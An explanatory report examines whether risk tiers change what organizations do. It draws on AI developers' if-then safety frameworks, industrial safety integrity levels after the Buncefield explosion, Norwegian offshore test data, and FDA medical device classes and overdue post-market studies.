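# Do risk classifications change what organizations do once a threshold is crossed?

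## What is a risk classification supposed to make an organization do?

A risk classification ranks things by how much harm they could do and attaches duties to each rank. Regulators, engineers and lenders have used such schemes for decades on chemical plants, medical devices, laboratories and large construction projects, and since 2023 AI companies have written them for their own models. This report calls the ranks tiers, though some schemes call them levels, classes or categories. A threshold is the point, measured or judged, at which something moves into a higher tier. The mandated action is what the organization must then do or stop doing, such as fitting a second shutoff valve, running a clinical trial or holding back a product.

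A tier on paper protects nobody. It lowers risk only if people act differently because of it, and every scheme of this kind relies on the same chain of events:

1. Someone measures the risk, by calculation, test or expert judgement.
2. Someone assigns the tier that fits the measurement.
3. The organization starts the mandated action.
4. The organization keeps the action up for as long as the risk lasts.
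5. Someone other than the organization's own decision-makers checks the tier and the action. This is verification.
6. If the action has lapsed, someone imposes a consequence, such as a fine, a closure order or a stopped loan. This is enforcement.

The process can fail at any step. Underclassification, which means assigning a lower tier than the evidence warrants, is especially hard to detect because the organization may then perform every duty of the lower tier, and its records will show no violation. Organizations have a motive to underclassify because a higher tier usually requires more time and money, but they can also do it by mistake.

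Lapses in maintenance can be just as hard to notice. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives its inspectors, explains how this happens with automatic shutdown systems. Such a system may sit idle until an emergency. Its components fail at random, sometimes without any sign, so the chance that the system will not work when needed rises until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. A plant could install the right equipment, stop testing it, and gradually fall out of its tier without any change in its paperwork.

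An invented example shows how quickly modest failures compound. Suppose that 1,000 installations all belong in a higher tier. Assessors put 80% of them there. Of those 800, 90% start the mandated action, which leaves 720. Of those 720, 70% keep it up, which leaves 504:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.504

All the steps succeed only about 50% of the time, even though no single step's failure rate looks disastrous. Each percentage applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying them does not require the failures to be independent. The calculation does assume that an underclassified installation never gets the protection another way, and in practice a few would.

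Verification and enforcement enter the calculation differently because they send failed cases back for repair. If inspectors in the invented scheme found half of the 496 failures and compelled repairs in every case, the number of protected installations would rise to 752. If only half of the failures they found were repaired, it would rise to 628. Inspectors who visited only installations already in the higher tier would miss the 200 that the assessors had underclassified.

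### Four older systems

Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade the automatic systems that bring an industrial process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous. The higher the level, the less often the system may fail when needed. The plant's operator determines how much protection a hazard needs, then installs and tests the equipment. In Britain, HSE inspectors check that work against good practice. In the United States, the employer even decides whether a process needs such a system, as OSHA (2000), the federal workplace-safety regulator, explained in a letter to a standards body. OSHA considers the industry's consensus standard when it judges compliance.

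In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration assigns each type of medical device to a risk class, from Class I for simple products such as tongue depressors to Class III for products such as replacement heart valves. But the manufacturer identifies which type its own product is and must produce the evidence required for that class. The agency reviews most higher-risk products before sale and can inspect the manufacturer afterwards.

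Biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, set the containment required for work with microbes and toxins. The scientist in charge and the host institution assess the work and choose the level, usually with a review by the institution's biosafety committee. The institution must also supply the equipment and training. The amount of outside inspection depends on the country and the pathogen.

Development banks such as the World Bank sort the projects they finance by how much environmental and social damage the projects might do. The highest-risk projects are traditionally called Category A. The bank's staff assign the category, the borrower, often a government, must study and limit the damage, and the bank supervises. People harmed by a World Bank project can also complain to the bank's independent Inspection Panel.

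In these systems, whoever assigns the risk tier often has something to lose if the tier is high. A plant operator has to pay for a better shutdown system, a laboratory has to pay for better containment, and a bank that classifies strictly slows down its own loans. Device classes are the closest to an exception because a regulator draws up the classification, but even there the process starts with what the manufacturer says about its product.

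### The if-then commitment

AI companies' schemes are called safety frameworks, which are published policies that set thresholds for what a model can do and tie safeguards to them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter against misuse or protection against theft. The idea took shape in September 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR asked developers to decide in advance which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections were needed to contain them, and which tests would give early warning. It also asked them to be ready to pause if protections fell behind and to set out how others could check that they were keeping their commitments.

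Those five cover the steps from measurement to verification but do not include a penalty. METR knew from the start that enforcement was missing. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as a trial run for later standards and regulation.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the earliest such policy in the same month and modelled its tiers, the AI Safety Levels, on biosafety levels. But the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had built, as Anthropic pointed out in that first version. An AI company therefore had to promise an action for its upper tiers before it could describe it in any detail, whereas a laboratory can look up what a BSL-4 room requires.

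Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and later joined Anthropic, described the general form of these promises in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The primer calls them if-then commitments, a term Karnofsky credited to another paper. The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development until they are. Anthropic (2026) uses the term to describe the principle behind its own policy, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats such commitments as a key part of the companies' frameworks.

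Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire, which the model crosses if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. This person has a college education but no deep expertise in the field, and can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months.

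The "then" sets two requirements. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the other protections. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

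The hard part is telling when a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run it. Karnofsky lists substitutes in descending order of realism and cost:

- Participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons work but use a harmless stand-in.
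- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat connection, and the transcripts supply questions for cheaper tests.
- The model answers questions about chemistry or biology that are strictly easier than the real task.

Most testing at the time used the simple tests at the bottom of that list. A model that fails a simple test is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore proposes that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

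An organization must also judge whether the action a classification requires has been enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. Crossing a capability threshold triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. A company can therefore start the required action on time but still make a mistake by deciding too easily that it has done enough.

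At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on release and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds as explicit triggers for action. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development, which is the strongest response.

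Escape clauses also make it harder to decide what counts as a broken promise. Both METR's proposal and Karnofsky's paper allow for clauses that let a company carry on if a less careful rival is building, or is close to building, comparably dangerous models. The company could then cross a threshold, skip the action and remain within its own rules. METR wanted a company that used the clause to tell its employees, board and government openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky concluded that such commitments would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and regulatory backing to succeed.

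### What would show that a tier changed conduct

Three tests help show whether a risk tier changed what an organization did: how often it acted when the tier called for action, how quickly it acted, and whether it would have done the same thing anyway.

The measured rate of protection depends on which installations are counted. In the invented scheme above, a survey of the higher tier would find 504 of 800 installations protected, or 63%. The true rate is 504 of 1,000, or 50.4%, because the count should include the 200 underclassified installations.

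An organization's response time should count from when the risk crosses the threshold, which may be well before the organization announces it. The effect of a delay varies widely. A plant that runs a test a month late has usually added a little risk, but an AI company that secures a model's weights a month after a thief has copied them has done nothing to protect that model. Under the commitment in Karnofsky's example, any release before the safeguards are in place is a breach.

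The hardest of the three questions is what would have happened anyway. An AI company might build misuse filters to reassure business customers or avoid lawsuits, even without a framework. Anthropic writes that it hoped its policy would act as an "internal forcing function", making safeguards a condition of launch. Whether the policy had that effect depends on what the company would otherwise have neglected, which a list of the safeguards it built cannot show.

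None of these tests measures whether the mandated action is enough. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company followed its own framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation would contain the risk. A company could therefore pass a compliance review with a framework too weak to contain the risk.

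Audits are the natural way to measure how often organizations do what a classification requires, though even a perfect audit can't show why an organization acted. An auditor compares a set of sites, files or decisions with the rules and reports the share that conform. If the records are dated, the auditor can also measure delays. An audit can catch underclassification only if the auditor also examines cases in the lower tiers and repeats some of the measurements. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, so audits may improve conduct, but an announced audit may also make an organization's ordinary conduct look better than it is.

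An accident investigation examines one failure in depth. Investigators with legal powers can recover maintenance logs, e-mails and testimony, and can often identify what went wrong, such as a wrong calculation, a test that nobody ran, or a warning that managers overruled. But they cannot determine how common such lapses are. Suppose an investigation finds that a plant had skipped its tests for four years. The finding may explain that accident, but if a third of all plants skip their tests and most never have an accident, only a survey of the accident-free plants would reveal it. Investigations also start from harm, so they reveal little about lapses that, by luck, have not yet caused any.

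Comparisons around a threshold come closest to the question of cause. Suppose that a lender scores projects from 0 to 100 and puts everything at 70 or above in the higher tier. Projects that score 69 and 71 should be nearly alike in their real risk and differ mainly in their label. If 70% of the projects just above the line get a full environmental study, and 55% of those just below it do too, then

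effect of the tier = 70% − 55% = 15 percentage points

Auditors who looked only at the higher tier would have found 70% and might have attributed all of it to the classification. Economists call the comparison of cases just above and just below a threshold regression discontinuity. It needs many cases, a recorded score and a threshold that nobody can manipulate. If assessors lower scores to keep projects out of the higher tier, the two groups are no longer alike and the estimate fails, though an unusual cluster of projects at 68 and 69 is then good evidence of underclassification. The estimate also holds only near the threshold, so it is of little use for a project that scores 95.

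The method can hardly be applied to AI frameworks. A company trains only a few leading models a year, and its thresholds rest partly on judgement. It also keeps a buffer and acts before a model reaches the threshold, which blurs the contrast the comparison depends on. Evidence about AI companies therefore has to come mostly from single cases, reconstructed from what a company knew about a model and what it did next.

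## Do safety integrity levels determine how industrial plants are protected?

Safety integrity levels strongly affect what engineers design and document. The protection lasts only if plant staff keep testing and repairing the equipment, and their record of doing so is mixed.

A safety integrity level applies to a safety instrumented function, which is the whole chain of equipment that detects one danger and acts on it. On a fuel tank, the chain might be a sensor that detects when the fuel is too high, a controller that reads the signal and a valve that stops the flow. Two international standards govern these chains. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts its rules to process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals.

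### What the four levels mean

For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, each level is a band of average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when the plant needs it. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the bands in the standard:

| Level | Average PFD | Failures when needed |
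|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Most of this probability comes from dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test or an emergency. Suppose that such failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a test every τ hours finds them all and leads to prompt repair. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. Just before the next test it is about λτ. The average over the interval is half of that:

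PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

Take a device with one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the result is

0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, which is SIL 2

With a test every three years it is

0.000001 × 26,280 / 2 = 0.013, which is SIL 1

The device crosses the threshold when the interval reaches 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months, but the equipment label and the drawings are still marked SIL 2.

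A safety function usually has several parts, and their failure rates add up. Lundteigen and colleagues give an example with hypothetical but realistic rates, per million hours, of 1 for the sensor, 0.1 for the controller and 3 for the valve. The total is 4.1, so yearly testing gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.018, which is only SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the operator would have to test all three parts at least every 4,878 hours, a little under seven months. The valve accounts for almost three quarters of the total failure rate, so a better sensor would barely help.

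The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault, but HSE warns its inspectors that tests sometimes miss some. Staff can't test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without destroying it, and they can test some other components properly only when the process is shut down. Suppose the yearly test on the first device above finds 90% of dangerous failures and the other 10% stay hidden for a working life of 20 years. The faults the test can find contribute about 0.0039 to the average PFD, and the hidden ones contribute 0.0088. The total is 0.0127, which is SIL 1, even though the operator has never missed a test. An inspector who checked only the test dates would find nothing wrong.

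### How an operator sets the target

Before buying anything, the operator has to decide which level a hazard needs. A common method is layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which compares the expected frequency of an accident with the frequency the operator is prepared to tolerate. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses*, tabulated the figures from 15 such analyses of British fuel depots. One of them runs as follows:

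1. The analyst adds up how often something could start an overfill, such as a worker sending fuel to the wrong tank. Here the total is 0.0671 times a year, or about once in 15 years.
2. The analyst multiplies this by the chance that an overfill would kill someone. The assumptions are a 60% chance of ignition, a 20% chance that someone is in the area, a 50% chance that the person dies and a 20% chance that nobody detects the overflow. Multiplied together, these give 0.012.
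3. The analyst multiplies again by the chance that the existing protection fails, which is 19%.
4. The analyst compares the result with the tolerable frequency, which is one in a million per year.

The expected frequency is

0.0671 × 0.012 × 0.19 = 0.000153 per year

and the new function may therefore fail no more often than

0.000001 / 0.000153 = 0.0065

That falls within SIL 2. Most of the inputs are judgements, and adjacent levels differ by only a factor of ten, so a few optimistic assumptions can lower the target by one level.

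The required safety integrity level also depends on the method used to set it. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, report that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) tends to produce somewhat lower levels than the standard requirements in the Norwegian oil industry's guideline. LOPA takes into account other protections against the same hazard, so the lower level is justified only if those protections are independent and remain in service.

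### Fuel tanks after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited and exploded. The tank had a gauge that showed staff the fuel level and a separate switch that should have shut off the flow when the level rose too high. The gauge stuck, and the switch failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. A survey that only counted switches would have recorded the tank as protected.

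The official investigators recommended that operators of similar sites assess the SIL of their overfill protection by a common method. Operators sent LOPA studies to HSE, which passed 15 of them to its laboratory. Chambers and colleagues at the laboratory examined seven in detail, chosen to represent different kinds of site and delivery. They accepted the operators' descriptions without checking them, so their review is evidence about the reasoning but provides little evidence about the condition of the tanks.

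None of the operators claimed that its overfill system complied with IEC 61511, although the British edition dated from 2004. At 11 of the 15 sites, the last defence was an alarm that a person had to respond to. The other four had a system that closed the valve automatically.

The quality of the analyses varied widely. Many analysts copied failure probabilities from tables in the standard without showing that the figures suited the site. None explained how they had identified the events that could start an overfill. Estimates of the chance of ignition ranged from 3% to 90%, though some of the spread could reflect real differences between fuels and sites. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an assumption does, and it varied only one input.

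Some of the errors were large enough to change the target level. One analyst multiplied the risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together reduced the estimate tenfold, the width of one level. Chambers and colleagues considered both reductions inappropriate. Other analysts counted the same fact twice, for instance by citing the small number of staff on site as a reason both that nobody would be nearby and that nobody would die.

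The review's appendix makes it possible to compare the level each study's own figures called for with the target it adopted:

| Level the figures called for | Number of studies | Target adopted |
|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 3 | None |
| Some protection, but less than SIL 1 | 5 | SIL 2 in four, SIL 1 in one |
| SIL 1 | 4 | SIL 2 |
| SIL 2 | 2 | SIL 2 |
| SIL 3 | 1 | SIL 2 |

Nine of the 12 studies that found a shortfall set a higher target than their arithmetic required, which is the opposite of underclassification, at least on paper. Consultants wrote most of the studies, and they knew that the regulator would read them soon after a major explosion. The higher targets also compensated for weak data, which is why Chambers and colleagues approved of them. In the one study that set a lower target than its figures required, the company first planned improvements with no SIL rating,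 then moved up to SIL 2. The reviewers thought SIL 2 was reasonable because some of the inputs looked too pessimistic.

Underclassification is more likely among the three studies that found no shortfall. One of them used a tolerable accident frequency of one in 100,000 per year, ten times the figure in most of the other studies. At one in a million, it too would have found a shortfall. The appendix contains errors, either its own or copied from the studies. In one row, an accident is 15 times more frequent with the existing protections than without them.

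Chambers and colleagues did not check whether companies had carried out the recommendations. HSE staff told them that a number of companies planned SIL 1 systems, one level below the target in most of the studies. SIL 1 also became the common benchmark. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which industry, trade unions and regulators wrote together, called for fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 on large petrol tanks. Operators still had to analyse their own risks, but they now also had specific equipment to install. They had six months to compare their sites with the new guidance and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulator.

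The regulator then asked the 50 British sites with such tanks for new analyses. *A discussion of some common pitfalls in the application of layer of protection analysis* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the initial results. Operators supplied more evidence than in 2006, when most studies had relied on an engineer's statement and a single source, but many of the earlier faults remained despite the new guidance.

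In one study, two workers checked the level in a tank before filling. The analyst gave each a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would be wrong. But people who work together tend to make related mistakes, and a second check sometimes adds nothing. When it adds nothing, the chance of error is 1,000 times higher than the analyst calculated. An engineer at one company said it had always used the same error probabilities, but could not say where they came from. Other studies assumed a smaller danger zone than the one at Buncefield, where people outdoors could have died up to 250 metres from the tank.

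Chambers and Pearson do not count how many studies contained each fault, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Neither review counts the systems that operators later installed.

### Keeping the level

Protection can fail in operation even when the target is correct and the design is good. On 9 February 2018, a brief loss of power tripped an oil plant at Fahud in Oman, run by Petroleum Development Oman. The emergency shutdown valves failed to stop the incoming crude. JPT's *Incident Results in Evaluation of Functional Safety Life Cycle* reports that pressure rose until a relief valve opened, and crude filled the vessel that separates liquid from gas ahead of the flare. Liquid then reached the flare and came out of the stack as fireballs. Operators ended the incident by closing off the incoming streams by hand, and nobody was hurt.

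The investigators found that the design had achieved the required risk reduction, but the company had been less rigorous about the later stages of the equipment's life. Afterwards the company rewrote its entire procedure for testing safety functions, overhauled valves and added tests for leakage past a closed valve. It turned the recommendations in its design guideline into requirements, replacing every "should" with "shall", and introduced audits throughout the life of an installation. It also ordered checks at its other sites, evidently because it thought the problem might extend beyond Fahud.

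A safety function can also fall below its required SIL because of a clerical mismatch. The designer's calculation assumes a test interval, and someone must enter the same interval in the maintenance scheduling software. Hauge and Lundteigen report that the two intervals sometimes differ. Staff can then complete every scheduled job and still test less often than the SIL requires.

Norway publishes unusually good data on how such equipment performs. Its offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), collects routine test results from all production operators on the Norwegian shelf and compares them with the industry's own norms. In the table, riser valves cut off the pipes that carry oil and gas to and from a platform, blowdown valves release gas pressure in an emergency, deluge valves supply water to fight fires, and downhole valves close off a well below the surface.

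| Equipment | Failed tests, 2025 | Failed tests, long-run average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser valves, closure test | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Deluge valves | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |

Detectors comfortably meet the norm, but several kinds of valve still miss it after two decades of measurement. Most of the valves have improved. These figures are averages across facilities that differ greatly. For riser-valve closure, 30 facilities have a long-run average outside the norm, and 70 facilities ran the test in 2025. One year's results are weak evidence about a single facility, because the average facility ran only 12 of these tests in 2025, so one failure would mean a failure rate of 8%.

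The norms are not SIL bands, but the simple formula allows a rough conversion. Each device is tested at the end of its interval, when the chance that it has failed is λτ, about twice the average PFD. A 1.4% failure rate for blowdown valves therefore implies an average PFD of about 0.7%. The valve alone would stay within SIL 2's 1% limit, leaving about 0.3 percentage points for the sensor and controller.

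The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed Norwegian facilities nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025 to its highest level since at least 2015, growing at 40 of the 77 facilities that reported. Yet the safety-critical part of the backlog fell somewhat. This suggests that classification helps managers choose which jobs to protect when they fall behind, although a change over one year is weak evidence.

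The protection was incomplete, since several facilities still missed their own schedules for safety-critical work. Havtil had reported the same problem the year before. In Havtil's 2025 survey, more than 40% of workers offshore and onshore said that inadequate maintenance had made safety worse. This was the most negatively rated statement about the safety climate. These figures are based on hours of work and opinions, so they can't show how many functions have dropped below their SIL.

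The trade magazine Offshore reported that Havtil's auditors, at the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field, found deficiencies in how the company monitored process safety functions and found that a firewater system responded too slowly.

### Failure rates on paper and in the field

The failure rate in the formula can be as misleading as the test interval. Manufacturers often calculate it from a product's design or measure it in cleaner conditions than those in a working plant. Angela Summers, a safety consultant, cited industry guidelines in which manufacturers' figures for pressure transmitters were three to ten times better than users' experience. Control Global, a trade magazine, quotes a warning in the reliability handbook of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, that manufacturers' estimates of dangerous undetected failures are often ten times lower than those in general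 data handbooks.

An error of that size changes the level. If the device supposed to have one failure per million hours actually has three, yearly testing gives a PFD of 0.013, the same as if the supposed rate were right but the device were tested only every three years. With ten failures per million hours, yearly testing gives a PFD of 0.044. Both results are SIL 1, but an operator who relied on the brochure's figure would have recorded SIL 2.

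The same handbook attributes only about 30% to 50% of the dangerous undetected failures in sensors and valves to random hardware faults. The rest are systematic failures, caused by problems such as poor design, installation or maintenance. Buncefield's missing padlock was a systematic failure, so neither more reliable components nor a more precise PFD calculation based on random failures would have helped.

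Both articles are more than a decade old, and the rules on data have since become stricter. IEC 61511 now requires failure data that are traceable and based on experience with similar devices in similar conditions, according to *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021). The paper and the 2021 edition of the handbook both draw on some 30,000 maintenance notifications from the Norwegian petroleum industry. A safety specialist at Equinor told SINTEF that the company recommends the handbook as the source for its SIL calculations. An operator that uses such data starts from a more realistic failure rate, but a rate drawn from many sites may still understate failures at a badly maintained plant.

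### What the standards did change

Safety integrity levels (SILs) most clearly affect design. Lundteigen and colleagues explain that, under IEC 61511, a SIL 3 function must still work after one hardware fault and a SIL 4 function after two. A single set of equipment can be enough for SIL 1, and for SIL 2 functions that the plant seldom needs. A move from SIL 2 to SIL 3 can therefore oblige an operator to buy a second sensor or valve. At the British fuel depots, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new SIL-rated system, usually one that would close the valve automatically. Those recommendations followed an explosion and were made under pressure from the regulator, so the standard was not their only cause, but it gave everyone a common specification to ask for.

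An operator now also has to write down the tolerable risk, the target, the assumed failure rates and the test interval, so an outsider can dispute each of them. HSE's laboratory could find a double-counted credit or an unexplained probability in the fuel studies because the analysts had written down their calculations.

Testing became routine, and Norwegian operators now report thousands of test results a year. Many of these results have improved, which Havtil suggests may reflect greater attention to the quality of the equipment and its testing. That explanation is plausible, but Havtil has no comparison group of platforms without such requirements to test it. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) gives operators methods for recalculating failure rates from their own records and adjusting test intervals to match. If valves fail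 more often than the designer assumed, the operator should test them more often, but if they fail less often, the operator may be able to justify a longer interval.

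## Do medical device classes trigger the reviews and studies they require?

Once a rule requiring review before sale takes effect, manufacturers almost always have to comply. But regulators have repeatedly postponed such rules for products already on the market, and manufacturers often fall behind on studies due after approval.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns medical device classes in the United States, so the action a class requires may depend on whether the FDA has finished its own work.

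### Three classes and two routes

Congress created the three classes in 1976. Class I devices, such as forceps, need only general controls, including good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also need special controls, such as a patient registry. A device belongs in Class III if it supports life, matters greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and if too little is known to show that general and special controls would make it safe. A type of device can therefore move to a lower class as more is learned about it, even if the device stays the same.

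Most devices need no review before sale. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined about 50,000 devices that manufacturers had listed with the FDA. Of these, 67% were exempt from review, 31% went through a process called 510(k), and 1% went through premarket approval.

Premarket approval is the stricter route, meant for Class III. The manufacturer must supply evidence, usually from clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA also inspects the factory. Under 510(k), the manufacturer has to show only that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The reviewer works through these steps:

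1. The reviewer checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If it does not, the application fails.
2. The reviewer compares the technology. If it is the same, the reviewer goes straight to step 4.
3. If the technology differs, the reviewer considers whether the differences raise new types of questions about safety or effectiveness. If they do, the application fails.
4. The reviewer checks whether the description or test data demonstrate equivalence.

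Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical data. Each new device is compared with an earlier one, called the predicate, and a device that passes can serve as the predicate for the next. A product reviewed in 2008 might therefore be compared with the 20th version of something sold before 1976, and that original product may never have gone through FDA approval.

The two routes also differ greatly in cost and speed, according to GAO:

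| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fee, fiscal 2009 | $3,693 | $200,725 |
| Average cost to the FDA, fiscal 2005 | $18,200 | $870,000 |
| FDA's target for decisions, fiscal 2009 | 90% within 90 days | 60% within 180 days |

### The Class III devices already on sale in 1976

Congress intended all Class III devices to go through premarket approval eventually, but it made an exception for types already on the market. Under the rule set out in the Federal Register (2012), a company could sell such a device without approval until 90 days after the FDA issued a final regulation requiring approval, or 30 months after the device's final classification, whichever came later. Until then, new products equivalent to the old ones could use the 510(k) process. The premarket approval reviews did not start because the FDA had not issued the regulation, so manufacturers who sold these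 devices without approval were obeying the law.

More than 170 Class III types began on the lighter route, according to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*. By the late 1980s many of them were still there. In 1990 Congress ordered the agency to decide by December 1995 whether each remaining type should stay in Class III, and then to schedule the regulations requiring approval. The FDA published a strategy in 1994 that covered 117 types but set no completion dates. GAO checked on those types in October 2008:

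| FDA's 1994 group | Types | Moved to a lower class | Now need premarket approval | Still eligible for 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably high risk | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Other types in common use | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Likely to move down | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Rarely used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The total makes the FDA look stricter than it was. Of the 53 types that came to need premarket approval, 39 were rarely used, so the requirement disrupted few manufacturers or patients. Among the other 73 types, the FDA required approval for only 14, moved 41 to a lower class and left 18 undecided. The agency had given high priority to the 15 most dangerous of these 73 types and planned to propose regulations for them by 1996. The priority evidently did little to speed up the work, since 27% of the 15 could still use 510(k) twelve years after that date, compared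 with 24% of the other 58.

Between fiscal 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k), covering 24 device types. They included certain hip joints, dental implants and automated external defibrillators, which restart the heart. In the same years it granted 170 original premarket approvals. Leaving aside supplements to existing approvals,

228 / (228 + 170) = 57%

of the successful Class III applications came through the route that Congress had meant to be temporary. About two thirds of the 228 involved devices that the FDA's own database flagged as implantable, life-sustaining or posing a significant risk.

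The FDA still rejected many Class III submissions under the lighter 510(k) review. It found 29% of them not equivalent to a predicate (the already marketed device used for comparison), against 3% of Class II submissions. But a reviewer can reject a device for differing too much from its predicate without having clinical evidence that either one works.

The FDA cleared an estimated 67 more submissions of this kind after GAO's report, according to Cardiovascular Business' *GAO says FDA needs stricter policies for some device approvals, recalls*. The agency had started a programme in late 2009 to deal with the last 26 types. It had to gather evidence and invite comments for each type before deciding. A 2012 law let it use administrative orders instead of full rulemaking, but also required a meeting of outside experts on every type.

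FDA's *515 Project Status* lists final decisions on all of the last 26 device types, issued between 2011 and 2019. Ten types stayed wholly in Class III, ten moved to a lower class, and the FDA split six between classes according to their use or technology. The FDA finished the backlog 43 years after Congress created the classes. The many downgrades suggest that Class III originally included too many types, so requiring full approval for all of them would have led to much unnecessary testing. Yet 16 of the 26 needed premarket approval for at least some uses, and the FDA had not required it for decades.

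Two of those 16 were types of metal-on-metal hip joint. In May 2011 the FDA ordered their manufacturers to study them because of concern that metal particles could damage bone and tissue. In 2016 it issued the final orders keeping both types in Class III. Under 510(k), the manufacturers usually didn't have to run a clinical study before sale, though such a study might have been too short to reveal the damage.

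### Studies due after approval

Some questions can be answered only after a device has been in use for years. The FDA can make a post-approval study a condition of premarket approval. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can also order a study of a Class II or Class III device, including one cleared through 510(k), for example if the device's failure would be likely to cause serious harm. It can do so long after sales begin. A 522 study normally lasts no more than 36 months unless the manufacturer agrees to a longer one.

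GAO's *Medical Devices* (2015) counted the studies ordered since 2007 or 2008, depending on the type, and recorded their status in February 2015:

| Status | Post-approval studies | 522 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 62 | 8 |
| Under way and on schedule | 182 | 21 |
| Delayed | 43 | 19 |
| Inactive | 26 | 344 |
| Total ordered | 313 | 392 |

Of the 80% of post-approval studies that were unfinished, many were recent and others were meant to follow patients for years, so the figure doesn't show that manufacturers had ignored them. Among the studies still running, 19% were delayed.

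The FDA had allowed companies to merge 108 of the inactive 522 orders into other studies, for instance when it had sent one company separate orders for many similar hip implants. It ended another 107 because they were no longer relevant or because existing public data answered the question. The remaining 129 were inactive for other reasons, such as the company no longer selling the device. An order may have pushed some of these devices off the market, but some companies might have dropped them anyway. Of the 40 studies still running, almost half were delayed, and the delayed ones had been open for about four years on average.

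The FDA's current list of post-approval studies, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, shows a similar pattern. Of the roughly 300 studies that are neither replaced nor on hold, 46 (about 15%) are delayed or have an overdue plan. The agency has changed some of its labels since 2015, so the apparent improvement from 19% may not be real. One delayed study concerns an artificial ankle that the FDA approved in May 2009.

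The record is worse for 522 studies. In FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database*, which includes an order from January 2026, 12 of the 21 active orders are delayed and another has a study making inadequate progress, which together make up 62%. The number of orders is small, and the percentage overstates how often a newly ordered study will run late, because finished studies leave the list while late ones stay on it.

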